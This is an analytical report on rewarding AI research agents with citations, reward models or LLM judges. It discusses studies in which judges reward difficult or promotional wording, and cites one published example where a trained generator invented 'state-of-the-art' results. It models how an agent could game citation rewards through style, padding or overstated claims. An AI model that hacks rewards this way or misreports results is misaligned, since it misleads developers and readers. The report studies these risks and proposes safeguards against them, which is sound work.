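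Comparing AI-assisted papers with unassisted ones will become harder. By the end of 2025, 89 per cent of biomedical papers showed signs of AI, and the few unassisted papers come disproportionately from native English speakers and authors who choose to avoid the tools. Future studies will need to measure how much AI changed each text, and how, instead of sorting papers into two groups.

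## Language models that score papers or learn from citations

Citations take years to accumulate, which is too slow for rewarding an AI agent during training. Developers can instead use a reward model, which predicts the reward for each of the agent's outputs. They can train the reward model on citation data or use a language-model judge, an existing model that they ask to rate or compare papers. With either method, the agent can earn more reward by using wording that the model rates highly, even if researchers would ignore it.

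### How judges respond to difficult prose

Kousha and Thelwall compared ChatGPT's quality scores for UK articles with expert scores. They gave three ChatGPT models each article's title and abstract and the instructions written for the official assessors, then averaged the scores from repeated requests. Because the official scores for individual articles no longer exist, the "expert" scores for 500 articles in each of six health and life science subjects are Thelwall's own estimates.

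ChatGPT's scores rose more with the difficulty of the abstract than the expert scores did. The table shows the scores' rank correlations with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which is higher for harder text.

| Subject | ChatGPT | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.329 | 0.124 |
| Psychology | 0.294 | 0.137 |
| Allied health professions | 0.291 | 0.072 |
| Public health | 0.218 | 0.037 |

In a random pair of the clinical medicine articles, the one with the harder-to-read abstract would have the higher ChatGPT score about 61 per cent of the time and the higher expert score about 54 per cent of the time.

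Random error could explain part of the gap, because it weakens correlations and one person's estimates contain more of it than scores averaged over many requests. But to explain the whole gap in clinical medicine, error would have to make up about 86 per cent of the variation in Thelwall's scores, which seems unlikely.

Kousha and Thelwall used the average expert score of each article's department as the article's expert score in all 34 subjects. Abstracts that were harder to read had significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 subjects, but significantly higher expert scores in only nine. They had significantly lower expert scores in six subjects, including education and politics. Departmental averages obscure differences between articles, but that alone wouldn't turn a positive correlation into a negative one.

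Harder abstracts may describe more technical research, which ChatGPT may value more than experts do, so these correlations don't show that difficult wording causes higher scores. Kousha and Thelwall cite a study of tourism research in which ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to papers with complex statistics and lower scores to surveys. Still, harder abstracts in many science subjects had slightly fewer citations, so an agent rewarded with ChatGPT's scores could learn habits that don't help its papers get cited.

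Language models and readability formulas also give conflicting results. Rangarajan and Krishnan had six open-weight models rate the readability of every NeurIPS abstract from 1987 to 2024. The ratings were stable until about 2022 and then improved, while all 15 readability formulas showed a decline. Rangarajan and Krishnan think the models respond to the fluency that AI writing tools produce and give too little weight to long words and sentences. The models' ratings may be partly right, though, because formulas can't detect features such as clear signposting. Human ratings of the same abstracts would help settle this.

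### Judges tested on rewritten ideas

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording papers while preserving their content changes the scores AI reviewers give them, but unevenly.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, tested whether judges can tell style from substance in short descriptions of research ideas. They took 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers and had a language model write several versions of each. Some changed only the presentation, for example by adding a grand vision or removing all rhetoric. Others changed the substance by removing supporting detail, introducing a logical flaw or adding real content.

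Ji and colleagues also trained a small model to describe each text's style to the judge and warn the judge not to reward that style. The table shows the results with and without the small model.

| Measure | Judge alone | Judge with style warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in score between a restyled version and a simple paraphrase | 0.566 | 0.501 |
| Version with stronger substance gets the higher score | 50.4% | 75.9% |
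| Strong idea in plain wording beats weak idea in persuasive wording | 55.4% | 89.9% |

Without the style warning, the judge scored the stronger version higher only about half the time. This is slightly better than guessing, because ties count as failures. The warning greatly improved the judge's choices but reduced the average effect of restyling by only 11 per cent. Some of the remaining difference may be random, since a judge can give the same text different scores. The warning may work less well outside the test if the small model learned to recognise the habits of the model that rewrote the ideas.

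### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a language model to predict which of two papers has more citations. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million arXiv papers, matching the papers in each pair by subfield and approximate date. The less-cited paper in each pair had at least 8 fewer citations than the other, and at least 30 per cent fewer. About 83 per cent of the pairs came from physics.

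The model reads both titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper. Tong and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earn a reward. The reward was 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one.

The best version chose correctly for 82.7 per cent of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7 per cent before training. Tong and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and required both answers to be right, so random answers would score only 25 per cent. However, the test left out pairs with similar citation counts. In every pair, one paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many.

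The judge was equally accurate on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training data. It was only 70.6 per cent accurate on 160 pairs of preprints from biology, a field it was not trained on.

A judge could do well just by recognising famous authors' work or fashionable topics, so Tong and colleagues tested it on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, and on 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. But their appendices describe no control for wording, and the judge learned from the papers' own titles and abstracts, including any promotional words and overstated results.

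Wording probably explains little of the 82.7 per cent. Suppose one paper in each pair has seven times as many citations as the other, and style correlates with log citations at 0.16, the top of the range implied by Boghrati and colleagues' results. Always picking the paper with the better style score would then be right only about 58 per cent of the time.

### Using the judge as a reward

Wording may matter more when a model learns from the judge. Tong and colleagues trained a second model, the generator, to read a paper and propose a follow-up as a title and abstract. It writes eight proposals for each paper, and the judge compares every pair of them. The reward for a proposal is:

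number of other proposals it beats ÷ 7

A proposal that beats five of the other seven scores 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71. All eight proposals build on the same paper, so they probably differ less in topic than two published papers do, and wording could decide more of the comparisons. This stage also used a smaller version of the judge, with 77.3 per cent accuracy compared with 82.7 per cent for the larger one.

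After training, the larger of two language models that generate research proposals beat its untrained version for 81.5 per cent of 200 papers from the same months as the training papers, and for 83.0 per cent of 200 later papers. Three other language models predicted which proposal would get more citations, and a majority vote decided each winner. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so no proposal had real citations.

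Much of this gain did not depend on learning from citations. Tong and colleagues also trained a generator with a version of the small judge that had not yet been trained on citations. That generator beat the untrained version for 73.0 per cent of the earlier papers and 70.5 per cent of the later ones. Two equally good models would each win half the time, so measured from 50 per cent, this generator achieved about three quarters of the gain on the earlier papers and three fifths on the later ones. Language models may share preferences for certain ideas or styles, and a generator could learn these from a judge that was not trained on citation data.

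In one published example, an evaluator preferred the trained model's proposal partly because it was "better-branded". The proposal had a catchy title and called its method UG-VR. But in the other two examples the untrained model also coined names, so the practice didn't originate in training. Proposals from before and after training also reported experiments that were never run. The instruction to write an abstract like that of a typical academic paper encouraged this.

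### Learning from ideas without results

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tried to keep authors' claims out of the training data. They selected about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 and had a language model write one paragraph on each paper's research goal and another on its idea. The instructions excluded results, comparisons with other methods, claims of superiority and unnecessary method names. This should remove most of the original wording, along with sentences such as "our method outperforms all others".

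Kale and colleagues divided each paper's citations by its age and sorted the papers into five levels, from under about a third of a citation a year to 40 or more. They trained a reward model on half of the papers to predict a paper's level from its goal and idea. The model chose the correct level for 48.0 per cent of test papers, compared with about 20 per cent for guessing, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.756 with the true levels.

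Much of this accuracy may come from the topic, because the levels don't adjust for differences between areas of computer science. A much simpler model based on word counts was right for 34.5 per cent of papers when it used only the goal, and for 36.2 per cent when it used the goal and the idea. A generator receives the goal and can change only the idea, so the reward model's overall accuracy is weak evidence of how well it compares ideas for the same goal. Kale and colleagues don't report the reward model's accuracy with the goal alone.

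They first trained the generator to imitate ideas extracted from the other half of the papers, then used reinforcement learning to train it on the reward model's scores. For 7,472 goals, three GPT models judged whether the generated idea was impactful compared with the idea in the real paper.

| Evaluator | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% |
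| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% |
| Majority vote | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

The evaluators agreed that reinforcement learning improved the ideas, but the share they judged impactful ranged from 20 to 82 per cent for the same final set. A percentage therefore means little unless it is compared with another from the same evaluator.

The comparison may also favour the generated ideas. Evaluators read ideas extracted from the real papers, mostly without claims about results, but read the generated ideas as the model wrote them. Kale and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluators may have stylistic biases.

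### A worked example

One published example concerns face anti-spoofing, or detecting photographs, masks and other tricks for fooling face recognition. The goal was to apply vision transformers, a type of neural network for images, to colour, infrared and depth images. The table compares the original model's idea with the one produced after reinforcement learning.

| Part of the idea | Original model | After reinforcement learning |
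|---|---|---|
| Reading the images | Separate transformer for each image type | "Multi-modal Input Processor", then separate transformers |
| Combining them | Joins the features and passes them through a fusion module | "Multi-Modal Fusion Block", which combines features at two levels |
| Pre-training | Aligns features using unlabelled images | Contrasts real with fake faces, and rotates the images jointly |
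| Fine-tuning | Adjusts the network to separate real from fake faces | Does this in two stages, starting with very few labelled images |
| Name | None | Modality-Aware Vision Transformer (MAViT) |
| Results | None | "State-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets" |

Some of the additions have substance. The rotation task, the two levels of fusion and the two-stage fine-tuning are specific enough for someone to try. But specific additions can still be unsound. The output describes the contrast between real and fake faces as self-supervised, meaning it needs no labels, but someone would first have to label which faces are fake.

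The names change only how the idea is presented. The "Multi-Modal Fusion Block" is a fusion module, which was already in the original model's proposal. Several of the named parts also have acronyms, such as MIP and MMFB, which make the idea look like an existing system.

The claim about results is false, because nobody had built or tested MAViT. The prompt had banned the phrase "state-of-the-art" and any discussion of expected outcomes. The commentary published with the example explains the idea's impactful rating by praising the concrete, technically detailed design. It mentions several of the named parts, but not the invented results.

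An idea with coined names and invented results can pass this evaluation, but one example isn't enough to tell how often this happens or whether the names and results helped. The extra technical detail alone might have been enough. Kale and colleagues also chose examples in which the final model did well, so these aren't a random sample of its output.

The example also can't show that reinforcement learning caused the naming. The final model coined a name for a network or framework in three of the five published examples. The model trained only to imitate real papers did so in two ("SSL4Few" and "ER-Mind"), and the original model did so in none. The naming therefore probably began with imitation, which suggests that some names got through the extraction despite the instructions.

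### The missing test

Neither Tong and colleagues nor Kale and colleagues report the test that would best separate style from substance, which is to restate all the outputs in one style and score them again. Here are plain versions of the two anti-spoofing ideas, starting with the original model's:

> Process colour, infrared and depth images in separate transformers, then join and fuse their features. Pre-train on unlabelled images to align the features. Fine-tune the network to separate real from fake faces.

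> Process colour, infrared and depth images in separate transformers, then fuse their features at two levels. Pre-train by contrasting real with fake faces and by rotating the images jointly. Fine-tune in two stages, starting with very few labelled images.

The second is still more specific, but the difference looks much smaller without the names and the claim. If evaluators preferred it as often as before, their preference would come from the substance.

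A full test would have a separate model rewrite every idea without knowing which system produced it. The model would remove coined names and unsupported results and keep the ideas to a similar length, and the same evaluators would then score the rewritten ideas. In Kale and colleagues' study, the final model's majority-vote rate was 21 points above the original model's. If restyling cut this gap to 14 points, presentation would account for about a third of the gain. With 7,472 goals, chance would typically change the gap by less than one point.

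That calculation depends on the rewriting preserving the substance of the ideas. The rewriting model might delete useful detail from the trained model's ideas, or add missing detail to the original model's vaguer ones. Either mistake would shrink the gap, making presentation seem more important than it is. Experts in the field would need to check a sample of the rewritten ideas against the originals.

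Researchers could also run the test in reverse, by rewriting the original model's ideas in the trained model's style without adding any new mechanism. A rise in scores would show how much the style alone can raise them. Paraphrasing the same ideas without changing their style would show whether rewriting alone affects the scores. Ji and colleagues' test already includes plain versions and paraphrases, but it uses ideas from published papers rather than outputs from a model trained on citations.

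### Extraction and restyling as safeguards

Kale and colleagues' extraction cleans only the papers that the reward model learns from. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the generator's text as written. That text can contain claims that were rare in the reward model's training data, and nobody knows in advance how they will affect the score.

*TIGER* (2026) applies the safeguard to the generator's output instead. Gu, Lin and colleagues train models to propose ideas that suit an individual researcher's taste, which a reward model learns from that researcher's ratings. A separate model first rewrites each proposal in neutral wording, and the reward model scores only the rewritten version, so persuasive wording should not raise the taste score.

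Neutral wording doesn't remove false claims. A rewriting model might turn MAViT's claim into "the method matches the best published results on two benchmarks", because a result looks like content rather than style. Gu and colleagues therefore penalise proposals that present expected outcomes as established results. They also penalise excessive length, so that the generator can't raise its score just by writing more.

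There is little human evidence on how well the resulting system works. Two PhD researchers compared ideas from the models trained on their ratings with ideas from GPT-4.1 and preferred their own model's idea in 36 of 60 cases, which could easily happen by chance.

A simpler safeguard is to standardise the format. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) describes an evaluation in which every idea had a title, a motivation of 259 to 330 words and a method of 449 to 866 words with equations. This removes most of the advantage of length, but a method section of several hundred words can still contain a lot of promotional language.

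The same evaluation removed one system's notes on its unresolved design choices. No other source included such notes, and leaving them in would have imposed what the paper calls an "honesty tax". If judges mark ideas down for admitting uncertainty, an agent rewarded with their scores will learn to leave that uncertainty out. Removing the notes makes the comparison fairer, but it hides information that a researcher would want before working on an idea for months.

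Restyling, like telling reviewers to ignore the writing, removes the reward for explaining an idea clearly. Developers could reward clarity separately, for example by testing whether readers can correctly answer questions about the idea. A confident tone or a coined name would not help readers answer them.

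## How much reward presentation alone could earn

An agent that improved only the presentation of its papers could probably raise their citations by between a few per cent and a quarter. The upper figure assumes that the usual links between style and citations are entirely causal. A single author would never notice the gain, but an agent that writes thousands of papers could learn to exploit it. The same wording could produce a larger gain if a reward model stands in for real readers.

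### A model of citations

Citations behave more like a product than a sum. *Universality of Performance Indicators based on Citation and Reference Counts* (2011) models a paper's count as its intrinsic quality, times the growth in citations typical of its field, times a series of random factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and style becomes one more term:

ln c = q + b × s + e

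Here c is the paper's citation count, q is the contribution of its substance, s is its style score in standard deviations from the average, b is the effect of one standard deviation of style, and e is luck and everything else. If style is unrelated to q and e, then b = r × σ, where r is the correlation between style and log citations and σ is the standard deviation of log citations.

Golosovsky (2020), in *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation*, reports that studies of different journals, fields and institutions put σ between 1 and 1.2. *Universality of citation distributions* (2008) fitted one curve to many fields and found a variance of 1.3, which makes σ about 1.14.

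The NeurIPS readability comparison implies a correlation (r) of about 0.05, and the promotional language study implies about 0.06. Some features have higher correlations. For abstract length, Kousha and Thelwall's 2022 review lists 0.12 to 0.15 in Didegah and Thelwall's three areas, but longer abstracts often report more findings, so presentation alone may not explain those correlations.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
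|---|---|---|
| Correlation of style with log citations (r) | 0.05 or 0.10 | Typical of large studies of individual papers |
| Share of the correlation that is causal | All of it | No study establishes this |
| Improvement in style | 2 standard deviations | From average to about the top 2% |
| Standard deviation of log citations (σ) | 1.1 | Middle of Golosovsky's range |
| Effect of each extra standard deviation | Constant | Untested outside the usual range |
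| Other papers, and how readers respond | Unchanged | Plausible only while few papers improve |

Two standard deviations is about 24 points of Flesch Reading Ease, or three extra promotional words in a 180-word abstract. The gain in log citations is 2 × r × σ, where r is the correlation and σ is the standard deviation of log citations. This comes to 0.11 or 0.22, so a paper that would otherwise have 20 citations would have about 22 or 25.

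| Result | r = 0.05 | r = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in standard deviations of log citations | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Extra citations | 12% | 25% |
| Chance of beating a paper with the same prospects apart from style | 53% | 56% |
| Chance of reaching the most cited 1% (previously 1%) | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Papers per version needed to detect the gain | about 1,600 | about 400 |

The chance of getting more citations than another paper stays close to a half because papers differ so much in luck and substance. The difference between two papers' log citations has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.1 = 1.56, so an advantage of 0.11 or 0.22 rarely changes which one is cited more. The last row uses the same formula as the proposed trial of editing.

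### Why a small gain matters to an agent

An author who writes five papers a year would need about 160 years to detect the larger gain and more than 600 to detect the smaller one. A system that wrote 10,000 papers, half in each style, could estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.02 standard deviations, one-fifth of the smaller gain.

The system can also test many features at once on the same papers. If it varies title length, sentence length and promotional wording independently and at random, it can estimate the effect of each from all 10,000 papers.

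Training can shift an agent's style without such a test, even if nobody set out to reward style. Suppose that in each round the agent learns to imitate its papers whose log citations are 2 standard deviations above average. Those papers' style scores will average 2 × r standard deviations above average, which is 0.1 if r = 0.05 and 0.2 if r = 0.1. If the agent's writing stays as varied as before, its style will move by 2 standard deviations in 20 rounds at the lower r, or 10 at the higher.

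A language model can rewrite an abstract in seconds, while an extra experiment may take weeks. If both raise citations by 12 per cent, an agent with limited time will learn to rewrite first.

### An estimate through journal placement

The editing experiment gives a separate estimate that doesn't depend on correlations between style and citations. Economists gave the original papers a 33 per cent chance of appearing in a good journal, and the edited versions a chance 4.1 percentage points higher. Feld and colleagues asked about eventual publication in any journal of that standard, so the answers should already allow for authors who submit to several.

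Let M be the number of times as many citations a paper gets in a good journal as the same paper would get elsewhere. The proportional gain in expected citations is then:

0.041 × (M − 1) ÷ [1 + 0.331 × (M − 1)]

| Citations in a good journal, relative to elsewhere (M) | Gain from editing |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3% |
| 3 times | 5% |
| 5 times | 7% |
| No limit | 12% |

Editing raises the chance of good placement by only about an eighth, so the gain can't exceed 12 per cent however much the journal matters. With M = 3, the experiment's confidence interval runs from no gain to about 10 per cent.

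Nobody has measured M for these economics journals, and it probably varies between papers. In Traag's model of citations in physics and mathematics, a paper's long-term citations are about m × (e^(φ × θ) − 1), where m is a constant, φ is the paper's underlying citation rate and θ is the journal's multiplier. If a better journal doubled θ from 2 to 4, a paper with φ = 0.02, typical of *Europhysics Letters*, would get twice as many citations, and one with φ = 0.16, typical of *Physical Review Letters*, would get 2.4 times as many. In this model, getting into a better journal, including through polish, therefore increases citations more for a stronger paper.

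Edited papers might also appeal more to readers within the same journal. Writing experts rated the edited versions 0.6 standard deviations better written. If r is 0.05 to 0.10 among papers in the same journal, that improvement would add 3 to 7 per cent. With M = 3, the total gain would be 8 to 12 per cent.

Referees' opinions predict citations largely because both depend on the substance of the research. Card and DellaVigna (2017), in *What do Editors Maximize?*, studied about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals, including those the journals rejected. Papers that two referees both rated "strong revise and resubmit" had about five times as many citations as papers that both referees wanted to reject. Editing that improves referees' opinions without improving the research should raise citations by much less than this difference suggests.

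The same data suggest that presentation matters most for borderline papers. Editors invited a revision about 25 per cent of the time when both referees weakly favoured one, and at least 80 per cent of the time when both favoured one without reservation. The average gain of 4.1 points may therefore combine large gains for a few papers with almost none for the rest.

Editors also seem to recognise substance quickly. Papers they sent to referees and then rejected had about 80 per cent more citations than papers they rejected without review. The journal published neither group, so publication there can't explain the difference.

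This estimate is probably too high for an AI agent, because editing seemed to help badly written papers more. A language model's drafts are already fluent, though they may still have unclear structure or too much jargon.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. It takes its name from Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities in monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms:

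| Mechanism | Why the measure fails | Example with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores partly reflect noise | The most cited papers owe part of their success to luck |
| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme values | An abstract contains 20 promotional words |
| Causal | Acting on the measure changes or bypasses its link with the goal | An author lengthens an abstract without adding findings |
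| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | An agent overstates results to earn citations |

Style has a tiny regressional effect in a single round of selection. Among papers 2 standard deviations above average in log citations, style contributes only 2 × r² = 0.005 or 0.02 standard deviations, for r = 0.05 or 0.1. An agent that sets its style 2 standard deviations above average gains 2 × r = 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, which is 10 to 20 times as much. Citations can therefore be a reasonable guide to papers whose authors ignore citations, but a much worse reward for an agent that can adjust its wording.

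El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing a flawed measure depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is very large. If such gaps are common enough, pushing the measure further can harm the goal; otherwise, it merely stops helping.

Suppose 100 cautious papers get 20 citations each. Of 100 papers with sensational, unsupported claims, 99 get 10 citations and one gets 2,000. The sensational papers average 29.9 citations, so a reward based on raw counts favours them. A reward based on ln(1 + c), where c is a paper's citation count, reverses this, because the cautious papers average 3.04 and the sensational ones 2.45.

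### What could make the gain smaller

Confounding is the most obvious reason to expect a gain of less than 12 to 25 per cent. If only half of each correlation is causal, the gain is about 6 to 12 per cent, and if none of it is, there is no gain. But collider bias within journals may be hiding a real benefit.

The gain from a successful style shrinks as rivals copy it. Suppose 100 papers share 2,000 citations, and a new style makes a paper 25 per cent more likely to be cited than a paper without it. The first paper to adopt it gets almost 25 citations instead of 20. If half the papers adopt it, they get 22.2 each and the others get 17.8. If they all adopt it, each gets 20 again. A reward based on normalised citation counts would follow the same pattern even if the total number of citations grew, because the average would grow too. If an agent wrote a large share of a field's papers, most of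 the citations that one of its papers gained through style would be lost by its others.

Readers may also discount a style once it becomes common, as they may have done with hype. Manheim and Garrabrant give a physical example of this effect, in which someone chooses a site for its measured wind and then builds so many windmills there that the wind weakens. A correlation from papers written before 2022 reflects the behavior of readers who had not yet seen thousands of papers polished in the same way.

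### What could make the gain larger

Readability formulas measure clarity badly, which weakens their correlation with citations. If a formula's scores correlate with real clarity at 0.5 and are related to citations only through clarity, a measured correlation of 0.05 between the scores and citations means that clarity itself correlates with citations at 0.10. Improving clarity would then raise citations more than studies of the formula suggest.

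An agent can also improve several features at once. If four unrelated features each correlate with log citations at 0.05, and the agent improves each by 2 standard deviations, the model predicts 55 per cent more citations. However, the text's combined score on the four features would then be 4 standard deviations above average, a level that only about one in 30,000 human texts would reach.

In the invented blood-pressure example, the plain version scored 60 Flesch points above the dense one, about 5 standard deviations. A program can easily produce text this extreme, but almost no evidence exists about how readers respond to it, so the real effect could be much larger, zero or negative. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because they involve a sharp change in behaviour.

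A reward model could also increase the reward from presentation alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers whose length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be longer. A model trained on such data may learn to reward length itself, and choosing answers by its scores would then make them longer but no better. Similarly, a reward model trained on citations might favour long abstracts, and an agent could then raise its reward by padding abstracts, even if padding gained no citations.

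The bias could be large. ChatGPT's quality scores for clinical medicine articles correlated at 0.33 with how hard their abstracts were to read. If difficult wording caused all of that correlation, an abstract made 2 standard deviations harder to read would win about 68 per cent of comparisons, compared with the 53 to 56 per cent expected with real readers.

The training method can also amplify small preferences for certain wording, because Tong and colleagues rescale rewards within each group of proposals so that small differences count about as much as large ones.

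Overstating results could bring the largest gains, because a false claim can reach a new audience. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response to an incentive a cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which some people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Similarly, an agent rewarded for citations may discover that it can attract them with unsupported claims. Correlations from published papers are a poor guide to how much reward this could bring, since reviewers have already removed some of the worst exaggeration.

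### Gains that help readers and gains that mislead them

A citation gained through presentation helps readers if the person citing the paper would still cite it for the same point after checking the full text. The table applies this test to the invented trial in which daily walkers' mean blood pressure was five points lower than that of the other participants after three months.

| Change | Why citations might rise | Effect on readers |
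|---|---|---|
| Put "walking" and "blood pressure" in the title | More searches find the paper | Helps |
| State the five-point difference in the first sentence | Readers can find and quote the result | Helps |
| Call the result "unprecedented" | Attention moves from similar trials to this one | Misleads if other trials found the same |
| Leave out "after three months" | The result seems to apply to long-term walking | Misleads |
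| Use the title "Daily walking prevents strokes" | Stroke researchers cite the paper | Misleads, because the trial did not measure strokes |

Developers could estimate how much of a gain in citations is helpful by reading a sample of the sentences that cite each version. Suppose the plain version has 20 citations, all accurate, and the revised version has 25, 22 of them accurate. Then at most two of the five extra citations reflect better communication.

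Better presentation can help readers and still make an agent's research look better than it is. If clearer abstracts raise citations by 12 per cent, a developer who uses citations to measure discovery will see progress even if the discoveries are no better.

### Adjusting the reward for style

A developer could estimate the effect of style and subtract it:

adjusted reward = ln c − (estimated b) × s

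This adjustment works only if the estimate of b is causal. Suppose a study of published papers estimates b at 0.11, but the true effect is 0.04. Each standard deviation of better style would then lower the adjusted reward by 0.07, and the agent would learn to write badly. An agent could also switch to features that the style score doesn't cover.

The developer could get a better estimate by randomly varying the wording of the agent's own papers while keeping the substance the same. This would take 400 to 1,600 papers per version, which a large system could produce, but the developer would have to repeat the experiment as readers' responses changed. If the developer adjusted the reward only for features that don't inform anyone, such as unsupported praise, the agent would still be rewarded for writing clearly.

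*Embedded Agency* suggests Bayesian reasoning as a remedy for regressional effects. A developer using it would move each extreme score towards the average to allow for luck. This gives a more realistic estimate of a highly cited paper's quality, but if the same rule applies to every paper, their order stays the same, so the agent still earns more for the version with more citations.

Adjusting for the journal would remove the citations that a polished paper gains by getting into a better journal. It could also remove the reward for sound methods, because Traag suggests that these may affect citations only by helping a paper into a better journal. Traag cites a 2008 study by Adams and colleagues in which citations adjusted for the journal did not correlate with expert evaluations.

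### Waiting for real citations

Rewarding an agent with real citations instead of predicted ones would be slow, but it would stop the agent from exploiting a reward model's mistakes. Style would still affect real readers. In the 2011 model of citations as a product, the random part shrinks over time and the paper's fixed quality remains. Golosovsky's model has a similar fixed term, fitness, which represents a paper's appeal to readers and is mostly set when the paper appears. If presentation is part of that appeal, waiting averages out luck but not the effect of presentation, which becomes easier to detect.

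In Golosovsky's model, people first find a paper directly, for example in a database or a journal. Later, more of them find it in the reference lists of papers that already cite it. A good title that attracts early citations could therefore also lead to more citations years later.

A paper's position in arXiv's daily announcement affects its visibility for only a day, but *Last but not Least* (2010) reports that the position still correlates with citations years later. Some of that correlation may come from authors timing their best papers to appear at the top of the list.

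### Checking claims against evidence

Before giving a reward, a developer could compare each claim in the title and abstract with the paper's data. This is easier when the author is an AI agent rather than a human, because the developer can keep the agent's code, data and failed experiments, and rerun the analysis. The developer could then penalise "prevents strokes" without penalising a clear statement of the five-point difference.

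The penalty has to account for how often the checker misses an overstatement. If an overstatement adds 0.22 to the log reward and the checker catches half of such cases, the penalty must exceed 0.44 for overstating to lower the reward on average. A claim that might gain thousands of citations would need a much larger penalty.

Some misleading wording is hard to check. To test "unprecedented", a checker would have to search the earlier literature as well as rerun the analysis. It would also have to look for missing information, since an abstract that leaves out "after three months" can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.
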